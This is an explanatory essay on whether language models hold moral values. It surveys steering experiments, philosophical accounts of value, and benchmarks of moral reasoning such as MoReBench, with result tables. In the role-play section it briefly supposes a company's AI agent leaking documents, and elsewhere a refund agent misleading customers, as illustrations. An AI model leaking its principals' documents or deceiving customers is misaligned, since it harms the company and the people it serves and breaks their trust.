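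It is harder to show that the representation shaped the model's ordinary answers. Adding a direction tests the effect of having more of it than usual. Subtracting a fixed amount may remove more than was there and push the activation the opposite way. Blocking a signal, as Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci did, comes closer to testing what the model normally relies on, although Vicuna's response shows that the outcome can be hard to predict.

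A model may not be committed to a concept even if that concept regularly affects its answers. A novelist needs to understand loyalty to write a convincing traitor, and a language model needs some representation of loyalty to predict what a traitor or a patriot will say next. This is clearest in the models that had not yet been through post-training. They had directions for all five foundations and responded to steering, but they had only been trained to continue text of every moral outlook. In the Qwen families, steering moved these models' questionnaire scores two to four times as much as those of the post-trained assistants.

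## What it would take to show that a model holds a value

A model that has only learned to predict text can represent loyalty well enough for steering to raise its loyalty score. Whether it could value loyalty depends on what a value is. A value might be a stable disposition, an internal state that guides conduct, a trait of a character the model plays, or something that requires feeling or responsibility. These accounts require different evidence, and labels on text are stronger evidence under some accounts than others.

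### A stable disposition

On the least demanding account, a model values honesty if it reliably chooses the honest option and defends it on grounds of honesty. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps to predict its behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the stance with Dennett's example of a chess program. Assuming that the program "wants" to protect its queen is a more practical way to predict its next move than studying its code, but the assumption implies nothing about the program's real nature.

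The evidence for a disposition comes from choices in many situations. Libert and colleagues describe a system's *policy* as a mapping from situations to verdicts. The policy is coherent if its verdicts change when the morally relevant features of a situation change, and otherwise stay the same. They apply this to a whole deployment, meaning the model together with its software, tools and sampling settings. On this account, the same model could value honesty in one product and not in another.

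By labelling many answers, researchers can establish that a model tends to justify its choices in a certain way, which is half of the disposition. They have to observe the choices separately, because the labels may not predict them. Samway and colleagues found no strong correlation between the kind of reasons a model gave and how often it saved the larger group.

The account may also attribute values to too many things. An email filter reliably blocks fraudulent messages, but nobody would say that it values honesty. A defender could reply that the filter's disposition is too narrow, since it doesn't extend to questions such as whether a eulogy should mention the dead man's debts. It would be harder to deny that a model values honesty if its choices and reasons favoured honesty across many unfamiliar situations.

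### A state that guides conduct

A stricter account requires something inside the model that produces the honest choices, and researchers have to intervene in the model to find it. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that had learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, and its behaviour changed when they altered that representation. The alteration was needed to show that the model used the representation, because a model may contain information that it doesn't use.

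Showing that a model holds a value takes more evidence than the Othello experiment provided. That model learned to predict legal moves rather than winning ones, so nothing suggests that it preferred to win. Similarly, a representation of honesty might only let a model identify honest acts. A better test would weaken that representation in an agent that handles refunds, during a conversation where nobody mentions honesty. If the agent then misled customers but kept its other skills, that would be evidence that the representation guides its conduct.

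Labels on text can help researchers choose which representation to examine, but they cannot show that it affects anything. The steering experiments come closer to showing that a model holds a value, but they mostly changed the model's questionnaire ratings and the theories it named, not its conduct.

### A trait of a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a different way to interpret a chatbot's apparent values. A dialogue prompt describes a character, such as a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. The conversation is added to that text, so a user can gradually lead the model to play a different character. The paper compares the model to an improvising actor because it doesn't settle on one fully defined character in advance. At any point, many characters are consistent with the conversation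 so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

"Role play with large language models" gives the example of a game of 20 questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers yes or no until the player gives up and asks what it was. If the player has the chatbot generate that last answer again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies, which would show that it had never chosen one.

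Researchers could adapt the game to moral reasons by asking a model whether it would push the man off the footbridge and instructing it to have one decisive reason in mind without revealing it. After a few yes-or-no questions, they would ask for the reason and regenerate the reply many times. If the model cited the man's rights in some replies and the law in others, that would show it had not settled on a reason when it gave the verdict. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could be an exception if it recorded its choice in text hidden from the user. Current reasoning models write this kind of text, so researchers should run the test with and without it.

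Moral-psychology labels are most useful if the assistant is treated as a character that the model plays. Readers infer what a character in a novel values from what the character says and does, and researchers can do the same with an assistant. They would also have to check that the trait persists through a long conversation and through attempts to draw the model into another role. But the value would belong to the character. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the underlying model has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and that there is no "true authentic voice" behind the parts it plays.

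Their paper is mainly about models before post-training, and post-training may make one character much more stable than the others. They concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one matters less when the model can act on the world, for example by sending email. If a company's agent leaks documents, the company has the same problem whether the agent was disloyal or was playing a disloyal character.

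### Feeling and responsibility

The most demanding account limits values to beings that can care about something or answer for what they do. Freire and colleagues write that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it. They also point out that a model's moral decisions do not affect the model the way people's decisions affect their own lives.

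Labelling a chatbot's text cannot provide evidence that the chatbot feels anything. It can write "I care about her suffering" because people have written many such sentences. Researchers have instead proposed looking for structural features that theories of consciousness treat as important, but the theories disagree. Some hold that the right functional organisation would be enough for consciousness in any material, while others tie consciousness to living bodies.

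Experts are sceptical that present AI systems are conscious and much less certain about future ones. In a 2020 survey of philosophers cited by Freire and colleagues, conducted before ChatGPT was released, about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82% rejected or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 1% for the chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100.

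Under this account, a perfectly consistent model that always acted honestly could still have no values. Some philosophers would accept that conclusion, while others would say it makes the word "value" useless for deciding which systems to trust.

### Performance and competence

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this dispute in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*. They distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, quotes their claim that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will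 perform reliably at scale.

A model trained on thousands of discussions of the Heinz dilemma could perform well on it without competence. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling such performance from competence the *facsimile problem*. This resembles the moral ventriloquism that Kasat and colleagues suspect. Haas and colleagues recommend questions that a model cannot have seen and for which familiar patterns are misleading. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model relying on familiar patterns might raise the usual objections to incest, even though no relatives have had sex.

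A further difficulty, *moral multidimensionality*, is that many considerations bear on a case and their importance depends on the context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be acceptable when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Researchers can test a model by changing the purpose of the lie and the day separately. A competent model's verdict should change only with the purpose. This tests the reasons behind a verdict without relying on the model's account of them, although a model that had memorised the surprise-party exception would also pass.

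The sources describe the remaining difficulty, pluralism, in different ways. UAB Reporter presents it as moral variation between cultures and areas of life, which may require an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Freire and colleagues describe it as one model's ability to speak from several incompatible moral standpoints without having a stable one of its own, and they consider this the most serious of the three difficulties.

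The ability to speak from several moral standpoints can be useful. A good ethics teacher can argue for both Kant and Bentham, and an adviser to people of different faiths needs a similar skill. The teacher also has views of her own, which stay the same whichever side she has just argued. To test whether this is true of a model, researchers could have it argue each side of a dilemma, then ask for its own verdict and check whether that verdict depends on which side it argued last.

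May does not think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be. Moral competence is different from holding a particular value. A skilled fraudster may understand exactly why deception is wrong without valuing honesty, and a sincere person may care about fairness but apply it badly. *Position* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should test both what models appear to care about and whether they can work out what a moral commitment requires in practice.

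### Grading the reasoning

A researcher can also assess how good an answer's reasoning is, whichever theory it belongs to. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticise existing evaluations for mainly checking whether models match human judgements. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare this approach to testing a system's mathematics by asking it to predict people's answers. The system could score perfectly by repeating common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

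They divided moral competence into five skills and had members of the public compare pairs of answers on each. The six models, all since superseded, answered 12 published vignettes and then 12 new ones in which irrelevant details surrounded the important facts. This table shows which models did significantly better or worse than people without training in philosophy:

| Skill | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
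|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant features | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 worse |
| Weighing the features | GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash worse |
| Giving reasons why they matter | GPT-4o better | No difference |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | Llama 3.3 better | No difference |
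| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash better | Gemini 1.5 Flash better |

Kilov and colleagues call the change a "striking reversal", but the differences are modest. They gave each system a score, β, using a statistical model in which:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

The human score is set at 0. On identifying relevant features, GPT-4o scored 0.33 in the first experiment, so its answer would beat the human one about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 in the second, so its answer would win about 41% of the time.

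The comparison also favoured the humans, because the researchers chose the best of several human responses to each vignette but used each model's first response. The new vignettes were both unfamiliar and full of irrelevant details, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the decline. Professional philosophers did no better than other people on any skill. They may have no special advantage in everyday cases, or the public may not recognise expert reasoning when comparing two answers.

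Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, had experts set the standard. For 1,000 dilemmas, 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for a good analysis. The criteria cover identifying considerations, reasoning clearly, integrating the considerations logically, giving useful guidance and avoiding harmful advice. Each has a weight from +1 to +3 if a good answer should meet it, or from −1 to −3 if a good answer should not. A perfect answer scores 100, and one that gets every criterion wrong scores 0:

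score = 100 × (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / total weight

*MoReBench* divides an answer's points by the sum of the criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs, and an answer earns the points for a negative criterion by avoiding the fault it describes. Suppose the criteria for the Heinz dilemma are +3 for weighing the woman's life against the inventor's claim, +2 for considering legal ways to get the drug, +1 for considering the effect on the inventor and −3 for recommending a crime. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but misses the legal options scores 7/9, or 78 out of 100, if it doesn't recommend the theft, and 4/9, or 44, if it does. The last criterion reflects *MoReBench*'s rule against illegal advice, so even a test of reasoning can favour one verdict.

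An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets. Chiu and colleagues mostly graded the reasoning that models produced before the final answer, although for closed models they usually graded a summary of it. They found that scores on mathematics, coding and science did not predict scores on moral reasoning. A separate set of 150 examples tested whether models could reason within five ethical theories, and the models favoured act utilitarianism and Kantian deontology. This measures how well a model can apply a theory, which it could do without being committed to it.

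It is harder to meet criteria written for a particular case with stock phrases than to earn a label such as "fairness" with them. But a high score on those criteria is still evidence of good analysis, not that the model holds a value.

### What a better way of asking recovers

Zhu and Lazar argue that *MoReBench* underestimates the models because it compares philosophers' lists with models' essays. When the models wrote lists too, they captured more of the philosophers' content, and the gain was largest for the small models. These are five of the seven models tested:

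| Model | Its own list | Its open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

Even the small models could list most of the philosophers' considerations. Llama 3.1 8B captured more of them than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open answers scored about 18 points lower. Almost every model therefore seems able to list considerations, while doing well on the open answers may depend on a further skill. The judge also applied an easier test to the lists, checking whether the philosopher's underlying point appeared rather than whether the answer met a detailed criterion.

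The models' lead in unique points also depends on what counts as a moral point. Zhu and Lazar classified about 59% of the points found only in the models' lists as practical wisdom, framing or awareness of uncertainty. These categories include advice such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, which Zhu and Lazar acknowledge some people would not count as a moral consideration. Without these categories, the lead falls from 2.26 times to about 1.4 times.

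Zhu and Lazar also argue that overly specific criteria lowered the models' scores. Some of the original criteria required an answer both to mention a consideration and to explain how it affected the conclusion. They reasonably object that this combines two requirements, contrary to *MoReBench*'s instructions. But explaining how a consideration affects a conclusion is part of moral reasoning, so simplifying such criteria may also have made the test less demanding. With the rewritten criteria, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4.

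The models' average before the rewriting, 70.9, is also better than it looks, because good human analyses fell well short of full marks too. Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality analyses of 30 dilemmas, and these averaged about 0.53 and 0.55 in the two groups of writers. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, those averages are equivalent to about 53 and 55 out of 100, which is lower than the models' average. If it runs from −1 to 1, as in the formula printed in the paper, they are equivalent to about 77.

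Zhu and Lazar's results therefore weaken the claim that models are ignorant of moral considerations. The results do not show that models use those considerations when they act, or that they reach verdicts for the right reasons, which Zhu and Lazar say is still an open question. The sceptical findings on wording and order also still stand.

### Recognising what matters in a noisy case

The favourable and sceptical findings conflict more directly over whether models can pick out moral features among irrelevant details. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) revisited this question with 1,000 generated vignettes and eight newer models, adding irrelevant details, unrelated chat histories or emotional texts from the study by Shaw and colleagues. These additions often changed the number of moral features the models listed, but the content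 of the lists stayed similar.

To measure this, the researchers used software that compares the meaning of two texts. They avoided an LLM judge because using one would mean assuming that it already had the moral sensitivity being tested. But a model that overlooks the same important feature with and without the distraction will look stable under their method, so they rely on earlier studies to show that models do well on the cases without the distraction. The software can also miss a moral difference between similarly worded texts, such as whether a promise was freely made.

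The newer result does not refute Shaw and colleagues because they measured choices, and a model could list the same features before and after reading about a foul smell but still change its verdict. The result also does not fully overturn the 2025 experiment, in which people compared the quality of the answers. Testing the newer models on the 2025 vignettes, with the same kind of human comparison, would show how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the method.

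Suppose a model handled unfamiliar cases, responded only to the details that matter, and made choices that researchers could trace to internal states they had identified and altered. It might still be imitating moral reasoning, but people also learn to reason about morality from what others say. Someone who believes that values require feeling could still call the model's reasoning an imitation, though someone who thinks of a value as a disposition or a guiding state would have little reason to.
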